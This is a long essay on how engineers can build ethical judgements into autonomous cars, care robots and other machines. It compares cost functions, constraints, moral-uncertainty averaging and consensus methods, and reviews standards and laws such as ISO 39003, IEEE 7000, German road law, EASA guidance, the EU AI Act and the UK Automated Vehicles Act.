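Control engineers have a promising reply to the charge that their methods favour utilitarianism. A controller can minimise a cost while obeying constraints that it may not break, however much doing so would reduce the cost. *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017), by Sarah Thornton, Chris Gerdes and colleagues, connects constraints with duty-based ethics and costs with consequentialism. In the taxi example, a city could prohibit any design that injured more than 30 pedestrians and cyclists, which rules out C, and then choose the cheaper of A and B.

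This allows for more theories than a single total does, but it leaves two difficulties. First, a machine may be unable to satisfy all its constraints. For example, Geisslinger and colleagues let their planner exceed its maximum acceptable risk when it has no alternative. This is sensible engineering, because a moving car has to do something, but a right that lapses whenever it can't be respected may be weaker than the one the rights theorist had in mind. The second difficulty, which Nozick raised, is where to set the limit. The city can write the number 30 into a constraint, but a belief in pedestrians' rights gives it no reason to choose 30 instead of 25.

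Geisslinger and colleagues intend their framework to be adjustable for different cultures, uses or even individuals, but they say more research is needed on how far culture may determine the settings. A planner that can be set to protect every group equally could also be set to give one group's safety no weight, so developers have good reason not to offer every mathematically possible setting.

Philosophers have a more ambitious reply, which they call *consequentialising*. They take a theory that seems to concern more than outcomes and restate it as a ranking of outcomes, by including in each outcome how it came about. For the infusion pump, an engineer could count each death that the pump causes as $k$ times as bad as one it fails to prevent. The automatic correction is then better if

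$$2k < 10, \quad \text{or} \quad k < 5$$

A person would accept the correction if they thought killing was twice as bad as letting die, but reject it if they thought killing was ten times as bad. If every theory could be rewritten like this, one cost function could work for all of them.

Campbell Brown, in *Consequentialize This* (2011), argues that some moral theories cannot be represented as a ranking of outcomes. A cost function always has a lowest value among a finite set of options, so it always identifies at least one acceptable choice. Some philosophers, however, believe in moral dilemmas in which every option is wrong. A controller can still pick the lowest-cost option in such a case, but its ranking cannot represent their view that the choice wronged someone. Hansson similarly wants a right to keep some force even when it is overridden. An engineer might capture part of this idea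 with a separate requirement that the operator explain the decision to the victim and pay compensation.

Brown also discusses theories that give different people different aims. Suppose a rule forbids every military robot from deliberately killing a civilian, even to stop two other robots from each killing one. If engineers rank outcomes by the total number of such killings by all the robots, with fewer being better, one killing is better than two, and the robot should shoot. To preserve the rule, they would need a different ranking for each robot, in which its own killings count most. Some philosophers call this consequentialism, while others think it lacks the idea that made consequentialism appealing, that of making the world as good as possible from everyone's point of view.

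Absolute prohibitions are also awkward. If killing is infinitely worse than letting die, even a tiny chance that the pump will kill someone outweighs any number of lives saved, so no hospital could use it.

The restatement also helps an engineer less than it seems to. To set $k$, she has to ask the hospital whether it would accept the correction, and once she knows that, she no longer needs $k$ for this decision. She needs it for new cases, where it may be wrong because a cost function can reproduce people's past verdicts without reproducing their reasons. For example, a hospital that rejected the pump because nurses ought to make the final decision might appear to have a $k$ above 5. It would probably accept a machine that killed two people but left nurses in charge, and $k$ would not predict that.

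### Shared principles

Since engineers cannot build one formula for every theory, they could look for principles that people with different theories already share. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress did this for medicine in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Beauchamp favoured utilitarianism and Childress a duty-based theory, but they agreed on four principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Philosophers call such principles mid-level because they are more specific than a theory but more general than a rule for one case.

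An engineer would work through the principles with the people responsible for a system. If a care robot's user refuses her heart tablets, the principle of respect for autonomy supports ending the reminders, while the principle of doing good supports telling her nurse. The principles help the team notice both considerations, but they don't determine which should take priority.

Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert made this objection in *A Critique of Principlism* (1990), arguing that the principles work as a checklist of matters to consider, with no underlying theory to connect them or resolve their conflicts. The principle of justice gives the city a reason to consider how it distributes injuries, but supporters of A and B could both appeal to it. Beauchamp and Childress expect people to make the principles more specific and balance them in context. A doctor can do that at the bedside, but an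 engineer has to finish the balancing before release, when the disagreements that the principles had avoided are likely to return.

### An overlapping consensus

The political philosopher John Rawls thought that citizens of a free society would always have different religions and philosophies, even if they all reasoned well. He hoped they could still support common political principles, each for their own reasons. Brändle and Schmidt apply this idea of an *overlapping consensus* to automated driving.

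Brändle and Schmidt want a middle course between two philosophers in the trolley debate. Johannes Himmelreich treats the ethics of autonomous cars as mainly a political problem of compromise between people who disagree. Geoff Keeling objects that a majority could choose an immoral rule. Brändle and Schmidt answer that a political solution needs a moral justification, but one that starts from moral commitments all reasonable citizens share. Their example is a society that programs all its cars on utilitarian principles. A Kantian who could not in good conscience ride in them might eventually be unable to use the transport system, and nobody could justify that to him by citing utilitarianism.

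Brändle and Schmidt's procedure begins with research into which commitments people share. Citizens may agree that people have a right to mobility and that nobody may impose a serious health risk on others, but these commitments conflict whenever somebody drives a car. Participants then try different ways to adjust such commitments, treating all of them as open to revision, and adopt the system that seems most plausible overall. Surveys can help identify the shared commitments. But Brändle and Schmidt warn that the majority's choices in the Moral Machine experiment are not enough to justify a policy, because people's first reactions still have to fit with their other commitments.

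How much guidance this gives an engineer depends on how much people agree. Substantial consensus might support precise rules. Brändle and Schmidt give the example of a rule that a car facing a dilemma must keep its direction unless swerving would significantly reduce the risk to the worst-placed party. If there is little consensus, a government could temporarily hold autonomous cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers. They find this stopgap unsatisfying because machines could follow better rules than people can. It is also hard to program, because traffic law relies on human abilities such as "anticipatory driving", which the engineer would have to define for a machine.

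The consensus might also forbid the cars altogether. Citizens may not agree on how safe a responsible human driver is, which would leave regulators without a standard for the cars. Or they may agree on values that engineers can't reliably build into a car, particularly if it learns to drive from data and nobody can work out which rules it has learned.

Public reason is a fairer basis for public decisions than any single ethical theory, but it is not neutral towards everyone. It excludes doctrines that count as unreasonable, and it depends on a liberal democracy where people can state their views freely. Brändle and Schmidt defend it partly because it respects citizens' political autonomy, their ability to live under rules that they would endorse on reflection. In *Autonomy, Community, and the Justification of Public Reason*, Andersson argues that the philosopher Blain Neufeld's version of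 this kind of defence will often become a reason to oppose public reason in realistic circumstances. This objection challenges one argument for public reason, but Brändle and Schmidt also argue that rules based on shared commitments would be more stable than a compromise that lasts only until the balance of power shifts.

An engineer's more immediate problem is that nobody has carried out this procedure for her car. She can start from traffic law, which already reflects some agreement, but she cannot work out a society's considered commitments in the months before a product launch.

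### Agreeing on cases

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges often agree on a result without agreeing on why it is right. He called such agreements *incompletely theorised agreements* in a 1995 article of that name. He was more interested in agreement on particular decisions than in the shared principles of justice that Rawls looked for.

A utilitarian, a rights theorist and a priest could all agree that a care robot should call for help when its user is unconscious, and an engineer would need only that conclusion to write the requirement. She could show a group of residents many short scenarios, keep the answers they agree on and return to the others later. The residents would not have to debate moral theory or give up deep beliefs to reach a practical result.

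The method fails when the machine meets a case that the group did not discuss. Suppose everyone agrees that cars should leave 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist, some because cyclists are easily hurt and others because they want more people to cycle. The car then comes up behind someone on a mobility scooter. Concern about injuries supports leaving the same space, but a wish to promote cycling does not. Judges can decide such a case after it arises, but software has to respond immediately. An engineer should therefore record the participants' reasons as well as their conclusions, because differences between the reasons show where the agreement is likely to break down.

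Agreement can also depend on who attended. If no residents of the poorer districts took part, a result that every participant accepted may still be unfair to those residents.

### Averaging over theories

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask what someone should do when she doesn't know which ethical theory is true. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, defends an approach similar to the usual way of handling uncertainty about facts. Where theories allow comparison, the person gives each theory a probability, multiplies that probability by how good the theory says an option is, and adds the results across theories. She then chooses the option with the highest total.

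Suppose a city official gives equal probability to a theory that puts pedestrians first and to one that protects whoever runs the highest personal risk. These invented scores show how choiceworthy each design would be:

| | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians first | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Highest personal risk first | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Average if the pedestrian scores count double | 10 | 9 | 5 |
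| Average if the personal-risk scores count double | 5 | 9 | 10 |

With the original scores, B wins, although neither theory ranks it first. This is attractive because a compromise that is fairly good on both views avoids a large mistake on either. But the result depends on how the two scales compare. Doubling one theory's scores doesn't change that theory's ranking, but it makes either A or C the winner, depending on which theory's scores are doubled. Neither theory specifies how many of its points equal one of the other's. When theories don't allow such comparisons, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend rules closer to voting, which avoid the conversion but still require probabilities.

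An engineer has no special authority to say that utilitarianism is 40% likely to be true. Averaging across theories also suits one doubtful official better than a divided city. If half the residents are certain of one theory and half of the other, the average describes a doubt that none of them has. For an engineer, the calculation is most useful for checking how much a decision depends on the scores. If one design came out well under every plausible set of scores, the city could choose it without settling which theory is right.

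### How much neutrality is possible

Engineers can be almost entirely neutral when they check requirements. A tester who measures whether a taxi injures more pedestrians than its target allows will get the same answer whether a utilitarian or a Kantian set the target.

The translation can be fairly neutral, provided that the decision-maker can express the answer to an ethical concern in advance as a limit, priority or weight. Many positions that people hold in practice meet this condition, and engineers can accommodate more by recording who benefits, who decides and who agreed. The condition excludes moral particularism, the view that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one situation and against it in another, so that no set of rules can replace judgement on the spot. It also fits poorly with virtue ethics, for a similar reason.

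The view that nobody should build the machine is definite, but engineers cannot turn it into a requirement on the machine's behaviour. In Menon and Alexander's process, a conflict with public norms only sends the team back to the requirements, so if someone objected to any autonomous weapon, the engineers would revise the design rather than abandon it. Allowing the project to end at that point would be a simple change that makes the process less biased towards building something.

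Engineers are least neutral when they decide which designs to offer, because tests such as ALARP remove some before anyone consults the people affected. They also are not, and should not be, neutral about human rights. If a city wanted taxis to take less care around an ethnic minority, this could be written as a checkable requirement, but the engineers ought to refuse to write it.

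## Should engineering standards name ethical principles?

An engineer who refuses to make autonomous taxis less careful around an ethnic minority could defend her refusal more easily if a standard prohibited doing so. Standards already give engineers this support on technical matters, such as how to analyse a braking fault. The committees and regulators that write them disagree about whether to do the same for ethics. Some leave ethics out, others require developers to consider it without prescribing an answer, and a few state principles, including one proposal for whom a car should save in a crash.

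### Silence and process

The British safety objectives in SCSC-153B deliberately leave out ethics. The American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, included ethics and then dropped it within a year. Its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* of September 2016 listed "ethical considerations" among 15 subjects for manufacturers to cover in a safety assessment. In its example, safety, mobility and obedience to the law conflict because a double-parked vehicle blocks the lane and a car can get past only by crossing a double yellow line. The regulator wanted developers to resolve such conflicts openly, with input from drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users.

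The replacement policy of September 2017, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, covered 12 subjects and dropped ethics, privacy and registration. Traffic law stayed on the list, so a manufacturer still had to plan for the double-parked vehicle, but the regulator no longer asked it to explain whose interests it had weighed. Both policies were voluntary, so the earlier one had only requested that explanation.

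BS 8611, the British guide to ethical hazards in robots, makes developers look for ethical harm but does not set how much of it they may accept. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023) assigns the safety elements to safety standards and the ethical ones to BS 8611. The March 2023 edition is current.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers went further in IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard in which teams use named ethical theories to find out what people value. A team describes how people will use a system, then examines it using utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, and can add a religious or philosophical tradition from the place where the system will operate. For a care robot that films a woman's bedroom, the team might use utilitarianism to identify fewer falls as a benefit and embarrassment as a harm. Using virtue ethics, it might find that carers become less attentive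 when they know the robot is watching. Using duty ethics, it might find an obligation not to watch someone undress.

The team then ranks the values it has found and derives "ethical value requirements" from them, which engineers can trace to features of the robot. The theories help people notice values but don't rank them, so two hospitals could both follow IEEE 7000 faithfully, and one might keep the woman's video for a minute while the other kept it for a month.

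### Principles in law and official guidance

In 2021, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The law requires these vehicles to have a system for avoiding accidents. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must account for the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

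Engineers can test much of this by simulating a crash in which the car must hit a person or a parked van, then replacing an adult with a child and checking whether the car's choice changes. But the law doesn't list the characteristics it forbids, so somebody has to decide whether body mass counts as a personal characteristic or just a physical quantity. This matters for a planner like the one by Geisslinger and colleagues, which leaves out age but estimates harm from how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed, and that depends on body mass. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the formula gives a change of 9.8 metres per second for a 30-kilogram child and 9.5 for an 80-kilogram adult. Other things being equal, the planner would slightly favour hitting the adult.

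China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical guidelines for driving automation on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation* lists their basic principles as human-centred development, safety, fairness and transparency. The guidelines apply to everything from driver assistance to fully automated cars. Li (2025) reports in *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* that the first priority is human life inside and outside the vehicle, and that in an unavoidable accident the system should seek to minimise harm.

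The guidelines also require a fully automated car to show driving skills and ethical standards at least equal to a human's. Engineers can compare skill through crash rates or reaction times, but they have no comparable measure of a driver's ethical standards, which vary widely from person to person. The ministry wants developers to test "ethical learning mechanisms" too, which would require someone to define what the car is supposed to have learned.

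The rules on responsibility are more definite, at least for simpler systems. *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (Wang, 2025) explains that drivers are responsible when the car only assists them. Under conditional automation, the driver, the developer or the manufacturer may be responsible, depending on the circumstances. Under full automation, it is generally "the automated driving system". That answer is of little help to an injured pedestrian, because software can't apologise or pay compensation, and she needs to know which company will.

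The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes an "ethics-based assessment" in its machine-learning guidance, alongside sections on safety and information security. The guidance's objectives include avoiding unfair bias in both the data and the trained models. Systems that work in a team with a human must also pose "no risk" of creating attachment, encouraging addictive behaviour or manipulating the user, and must not have "socially unacceptable characteristics".

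Safety engineers rarely promise zero risk, so they would have to turn the objective about attachment into something measurable. Suppose a cockpit assistant with a friendly voice suggests routes around storms. Researchers could have pilots fly with it for three months, then give them bad advice in a simulator and count how often they reject that advice. This would detect misplaced trust, which is only part of attachment. A pilot might reject every bad suggestion and still be unhappy to fly without the assistant, and the regulator would have to say whether that is acceptable.

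EASA is working to turn these objectives into regulation. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) records that EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers ethics, technical assurance and human factors, and the public had three months to comment. EASA planned a further proposal in 2026 applying the general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was still moving towards those requirements in September 2026.

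### The crash rule in ISO 39003

ISO 39003, *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), is the international guidance on the ethics of self-driving cars, and its first edition is still current. Its later clauses contain a good deal of guidance, offered as examples, on "the desired outcomes of those decisions", although the scope clause disclaims any such guidance and makes it look like another process document.

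ISO starts with seven ranked values adapted from those of the United Nations. Human dignity comes first, freedom of mobility second, and equity third. Security and safety come fifth, although the framework's stated purpose is to make roads safer. ISO can't intend developers to take the ranking literally. If they did, they could defend a faster, riskier car because mobility outranks safety, but one of ISO's 11 principles is to do no harm. Its example is a car that stays behind a slower vehicle when overtaking might be dangerous.

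Developers turn the principles into general rules that ISO calls maxims, a term from Immanuel Kant, and then into "driving action policies", conditions that must hold before the car acts. A maxim names an action, the circumstances and the purpose. For example, a maxim could be to push ahead of another car in a queue, when its driver will be frightened into yielding, to arrive sooner. ISO provides eight checks for maxims, including three that this example fails: whether the maxim would still make sense if everyone followed it, whether it exploits people who obey the rules, and whether the driver would accept it in the other person's position.

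Under one resulting policy, a car that can't reach its exit without making others brake should drive on and turn round later. This is easy to test by filling the exit lane with traffic. The policy also shows that a Kantian check can produce a requirement as definite as any cost function. ISO writes that its framework doesn't favour one type of ethical theory, but a utilitarian would want to know how much time the detour added and how little the other drivers would have had to slow down.

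ISO's policy for unavoidable collisions comes from a different tradition. Under this policy, the car should protect people before property and ignore personal attributes such as age and gender. If it must endanger one group of people or another, it should put fewer lives at risk when the difference in numbers is evident. Otherwise it should try to protect whoever it detected first, a rule ISO borrows from queue management. The policy gives cyclists and pedestrians no extra priority for being vulnerable.

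The queue rule can favour some groups over others because the order of detection depends on the detector. The detectors that Li and colleagues tested were much worse at finding children than adults. Suppose a car travelling at 9 metres per second can detect an adult at 30 metres and a child at 20, and both step out 25 metres ahead. The car detects the adult immediately and the child about half a second later, so the adult gets priority even though the car ignored age, as ISO recommends. A developer who adopts the rule should test whether some groups are consistently detected later than others.

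Other policies contradict their own explanations. ISO recommends that cars limit harm to other road users and make way for emergency vehicles, even if this means breaking traffic law. It derives both policies from the maxim that a car must not surprise people, but adds that illegal acts would be surprising and "should, therefore, not be allowed". An engineer programming a taxi to move out of a fire engine's path can't tell from this whether the taxi may cross a solid line. ISO's checks include looking for contradictions, so applying them to its own examples would probably have revealed this one.

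Developers may replace the values and principles with their own, and ISO describes the policies as examples. The guidance is also limited to cars at level 5, which can drive themselves everywhere and in all conditions. A driverless taxi that works only in certain cities falls outside the scope. The three road documents differ most on the question that the trolley problem made famous:

| | ISO 39003 | German law | Chinese guidelines |
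|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary guidance | Binding | Official guidance |
| Vehicles | Fully automated everywhere | Driverless in approved areas | From driver assistance to full automation |
| Life or property | Life first | Life first | Life first |
| Personal characteristics in a crash | Ignore them | Ignore them | General concern to prevent algorithmic discrimination |
| One life or several | The number counts if the difference is evident | No rule on numbers | Minimise harm |

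### Four principles in one argument

Porter and colleagues at York give named principles a more prominent place in PRAISE, a template for an assurance case built around them. Its top claim is that using a system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. They define this as meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. Menon and Alexander's template lets the developer enter any ethical position, whereas PRAISE specifies the four principles that Beauchamp and Childress proposed for medicine: justice, doing good, avoiding unjustified harm and respect for human autonomy. A fifth principle, transparency, supports these four and covers both how the machine works and how people made decisions about it.

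The principles don't all do the same job. The team first records who benefits, who still faces a risk after engineers have reduced it, and whose autonomy the system restricts. The argument from justice then uses those three records to judge whether the overall distribution is fair. Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. In brief, the records might look like this:

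| Group | Benefits | Remaining risks | Limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Cheaper and easier travel | Crashes, misuse of journey records | The taxi may make stops they would refuse |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, anxiety, being filmed | They can't easily opt out |
| Human taxi drivers | None without compensation | Losing their work | They had no say in being replaced |
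| Developer and operator | Profit | Lawsuits, loss of reputation | None recorded |

The column on autonomy covers concerns that a count of injuries would miss. A woman travelling alone at night might not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party, even if sharing the ride is efficient and safe. Porter and colleagues propose that the team find out which features of a situation matter to passengers like her and check that the taxi responds to them. Someone must also be able to stop a taxi that malfunctions, or it must be able to stop itself. Porter and colleagues think a trustworthy regulator could give consent for people who can't give their own, such as pedestrians.

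Next, the team looks for the troubling combinations of roles that Hansson warned about. No group may bear only risk, and a group that gains very little must receive more benefit or some compensation. Given the table above, the service would have to offer the taxi drivers something, perhaps retraining. The team also checks whether the service would reinforce an existing inequality. For example, passengers in general might gain while those in wheelchairs couldn't get in, or poorer residents might have to walk further to find transport they could afford.

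Finally, a mixed team and the people affected try to reach agreement through *reflective equilibrium*, a method from Rawls in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Residents might accept the taxis provided the council publishes air-quality measurements and reconsiders the service if the air gets worse. If the team can't remove a troubling combination of roles, Porter and colleagues assume that nobody should deploy the system.

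PRAISE openly includes an ethical commitment that some theories reject. Under design C, the taxi fleet that injures fewer people overall but more pedestrians, somebody who walks everywhere bears extra risk and gains nothing. The fleet would fail under the template unless the city changed the design or compensated her. A utilitarian might think this a poor reason to give up 60 prevented injuries, but he could identify the commitment he disagrees with because it is in the definition of the top claim.

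Porter and colleagues' template leaves open how to measure psychological harm or loss of privacy, how much of either is tolerable, and when a limit on autonomy becomes "undue". The last stage also takes time that projects may not have. Porter and McDermid, two of the four people behind PRAISE, had earlier contributed to UK-RAS Network's *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2019), which recommends that designers use reflective equilibrium in design reviews. According to a footnote in that paper, at least one contributor had found that such reviews rarely allow the space and time for it.

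### What a name can add

Alan Winfield, a roboticist who also contributed to the UK-RAS paper, made the best-known argument for naming principles in *Ethical standards in robotics and AI* (2019). He holds that all standards are implicitly ethical. Safety standards, for example, reflect the belief that products shouldn't hurt people, and standards for compatible parts reflect a belief in the benefits of cooperation. An explicitly ethical standard, such as BS 8611, addresses stated ethical concerns. On this view, a committee that refuses to discuss values will still write some into its standard, but readers will find them harder to notice.

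The railway criterion "at least as good overall" supports Winfield's point, because it sounds technical but allows one group's gains to offset another's losses. Still, his point justifies less than it might seem to. Almost everybody agrees that a robot should not crush its user, while many people would reject ISO's preference for saving the larger number of lives. A committee can't defend that preference by pointing out that it has always assumed robots should not crush their users.

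Writing a value down also lets outsiders find mistakes in it. Anyone who reads ISO 39003 can discover that the queue rule may disadvantage children. If a manufacturer had put the same rule in private code, people might learn of it only after a crash, if at all. But ISO expects some maxims to remain proprietary, particularly those about detailed manoeuvres. This weakens the argument considerably, because a car's position in its lane is that sort of detail.

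A named principle can reveal a requirement that engineers would otherwise miss. The UK-RAS paper includes the principle that "ought implies can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Shipping companies may want to move captains ashore to supervise several autonomous ships each, since one captain per ship would save little money. It would be unfair to hold a captain responsible for more ships than she can follow. Suppose she needs a minute to understand and correct a problem on one ship, and a collision could follow three minutes after an alarm. She can deal with three simultaneous alarms but not four. The company can measure these times in a simulator and limit the number of ships accordingly. An ordinary safety analysis might lead to the same limit, but the principle also gives a reason not to blame the captain if the company ignores that limit.

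Supporters also hope that named principles will let buyers and regulators compare products. A hospital choosing between two care robots may want to know how each responds to a refusal, but it can compare them only if the developers report the same things in the same way. ISO 39003 lets each company choose its values, lets an assessor use a different ethical framework from the developer's, and does not recommend how to express the results. Two companies could therefore produce ethics reports that can't be compared. The aviation objectives are more promising, because every applicant would have to address bias, attachment and manipulation, and the regulator could see who had the better evidence.

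### Disagreement and false assurance

Porter and colleagues report that public and private bodies published well over 80 major sets of principles for AI between 2014 and 2019, and that these broadly agreed on values such as transparency, justice, privacy and autonomy. This makes it hard for opponents to maintain that people disagree too much about ethics for a standard to codify even general principles. People disagree when two such values conflict, as privacy and safety do over the camera in the woman's bedroom.

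Luke Munn, a critic of AI ethics, calls ethical principles meaningless, isolated from what engineers do, and toothless. Porter and colleagues reply that PRAISE defines its terms, allows for reasoning about conflicts, and can accommodate unglamorous work such as checking where data came from. They expect principles to become enforceable as regulators adopt them. Their answer about isolation is the most persuasive, since an assurance case links a principle to particular tests. Their answer about meaning remains incomplete until words like "undue" have an agreed limit.

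National differences make agreement harder still. ISO notes that drivers in some countries yield at a crossing even to inconsiderate pedestrians, while in others the pedestrians wait for the cars. A fixed rule about crossings would fit some cities badly. ISO therefore lets countries and companies change the principles, but it also warns that cars from different producers will confuse people if their behaviour isn't harmonised. Pedestrians need all the cars in their city to yield in the same way, which favours agreeing on the behaviour city by city, or at least country by country, over letting each manufacturer choose for itself.

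Differences in manners also don't justify leaving every ethical question to each country. An international standard could let each country decide when cars yield and still prohibit cars that yield only to men. BS 8611, IEEE 7000 and ISO 39003 all help developers notice discrimination, but a developer who noticed it and carried on would at most be ignoring the standard's advice, even though they would be breaking the law in many countries.

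A list of principles is more likely than an ordinary safety standard to give false assurance, because companies can more easily claim to comply with it. ISO envisages companies certifying themselves against its guidance. It suggests that an assessor look for training in ethics, specialists with authority and a champion on the company board. A company could have all of these and still build a car that treats pedestrians badly. ISO even recommends that the overall tone of the assessment report be "one of encouragement".

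ISO offers some protection by saying that assessors should state clearly how independent they are, explain any weaknesses, and check that developers can trace each ethical requirement through to the finished car. A committee could strengthen this by barring anyone from claiming compliance without results for the car itself. A company could meet that condition by reporting how often its car detects children late, but not by merely stating that it had considered fairness. Readers could then use the figure to judge whether the company's consideration had achieved anything.

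### Who gave the committee authority?

Even a clear principle with good evidence may come from people with no right to impose it. Standards committees consist largely of experts, many of whom work for the companies that will use the standard. Attending meetings takes money and time that an association of care-home residents may not have. A resident who wanted to know what BS 8611 recommends about the robot in her bedroom would also have to pay BSI £232 for the 30-page guide.

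Voluntary guidance such as BS 8611 doesn't impose anything, but that answer is less convincing when a law relies on the standard. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a developer follows an official European standard, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. An unelected committee that decided how much bias was acceptable could therefore influence what counts as lawful.

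Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) that standards committees can answer the hard ethical questions themselves, record any existing consensus, or require developers to disclose the information that others need to decide.

A committee that answered the questions itself would face cases like the following. Suppose a diagnostic system is used on two groups of 1,000 people, with 100 ill people in the first and 20 in the second. In each group, it finds 90% of the ill people and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones.

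| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients correctly flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 67% | 27% |

The system is fair if fairness means equal error rates, but not if it means that an alarm should be equally reliable for everyone, because most of the flagged people in the second group are healthy. An imperfect system like this one can't meet both definitions when the disease is more common in one group. A standard that named fairness without defining it would leave the developer to choose a definition, while a committee that chose one would be settling a moral dispute on behalf of patients.

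Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt found that one major European standards body had usually recorded existing consensus. They warn that doing the same for AI could create a false sense of safety and leave the hard questions to developers and users. For example, the body's members might agree only that developers should take "appropriate measures" against bias, and each developer would then judge its own measures to be appropriate.

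They prefer disclosure by default, in which a standard would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting so that people with the legitimacy to make the ethical decision could make it locally. The developer would publish all the figures in the table, and a hospital that mainly served the second group could ask for a different threshold, add a second test before any biopsy, or refuse to buy the system.

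Disclosure seems the best use of a standards committee's expertise, because its members know how to measure error rates and don't have to decide which rates are just. It still involves value judgements, because someone must choose which groups and figures to report, and the error rates for any group left off the form will go unreported. Disclosure also helps only people who can act on it. A hospital can refuse to buy a diagnostic system, but a pedestrian who reads that a taxi detects her late can't refuse to be near it. Disclosure helps her mainly if a council or regulator reads the same figures and can keep the taxi off the road.

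The dispute matters more in practice now that the European standards are late. The European Commission requested them in 2023, and the standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. That November, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for some uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act was still changing in late 2026, and THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) describes new rules that apply from 2 December. The extra time lets the committees finish their technical work, but it gives them no more authority to decide what fairness means.

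Aviation has a somewhat better arrangement. EASA wrote its specifications in response to the same Act, but it is a public regulator and put its draft to open consultation. Anyone who thought "socially unacceptable characteristics" was too vague could say so. Few airline passengers will have done that, and consultation is weaker than a vote. But the draft named the objective, so they had something definite to object to before it became a rule.

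## Who makes the judgement that engineers leave open?

If a standards committee lacks the authority to decide what fairness means, engineers have to take the question to someone else, such as a legislature or regulator, an expert commission, the organisation that will run the machine, or the public. Whoever answers needs the authority to bind the people who will bear the risk, and enough competence to understand the choice. Their record also matters, because a body with both authority and competence may still never produce an answer that engineers can write into a requirement.

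Design C, the taxi fleet that most benefits its own passengers, would cut injuries from 150 to 90 per unit of distance driven, but raise injuries among pedestrians and cyclists from 40 to 45.

### Parliament and the transport secretary

An elected parliament has the strongest claim to authority, because it answers to pedestrians as well as passengers. In 2024, Britain's parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act, which lets the transport secretary authorise cars that drive themselves. The Act aims to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and British roads safer with them than without them. The transport secretary must turn these aims into a Statement of Safety Principles, get Parliament's approval for it, and have "particular regard" to it when deciding whether a car can drive itself safely.

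The law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland reviewed the subject for the government but did not choose the safety standard themselves. They received 404 written responses and held more than 350 meetings, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence*. They asked whether a car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. According to the department's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation on the draft statement, everyone wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but opinions differed beyond that. Lawyers could describe the options, but they had no better claim than anyone else to choose how much danger the public should accept. The commissions recommended that the law require the transport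 secretary to publish a standard.

The draft statement of June 2026 contains ten principles and sets the standard at the statutory minimum, which is the safety of a careful and competent human driver. The Department notes that such a driver is better than the average one, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Comparisons with human drivers should therefore use British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This answers much of Lundgren's complaint about flattering baselines, but it makes the standard harder to measure, because crash records don't separate careful drivers from the rest. The Department cites Waymo's injury figures, but concludes from them only that current driverless cars outperform an "average human driver".

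It also declined to set a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. Small early fleets won't drive far enough to prove that they have met one, local police records are sometimes unreliable, and nobody can count a car's crashes before authorising it. These are good reasons, but they leave the engineer without a numerical target.

On fairness, the Department asked in 2025 what evidence would show how the cars affect different road users and people with protected characteristics, such as age and disability. It also asked whether the statement should include a fairness principle, whether that should cover all road users, and how to monitor it. Its documents contain three versions of what fairness might require:

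| Wording | Where it appears | Result for design C |
|---|---|---|
| Safer roads should not come at the expense of any group's safety | The 2025 questions and the 2026 explanation | Fails |
| Nobody should face more risk than the overall population | The 2025 questions, as a general consideration | Fails unless everyone's risk is equal |
| Cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group" | Draft principle 6 | Depends on what "disproportionate" means |

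The second version in effect requires everyone's risk to be equal, because if nobody's risk may exceed the average, nobody's can fall below it. The third version, which the transport secretary would have to consider, is the loosest. A company could argue that 5 extra injuries are proportionate to the 65 it prevents. A cycling group could reply that injuries to pedestrians and cyclists rise by an eighth while injuries to everyone else fall by 59%. The Department could settle this by stating what an increase has to be proportionate to.

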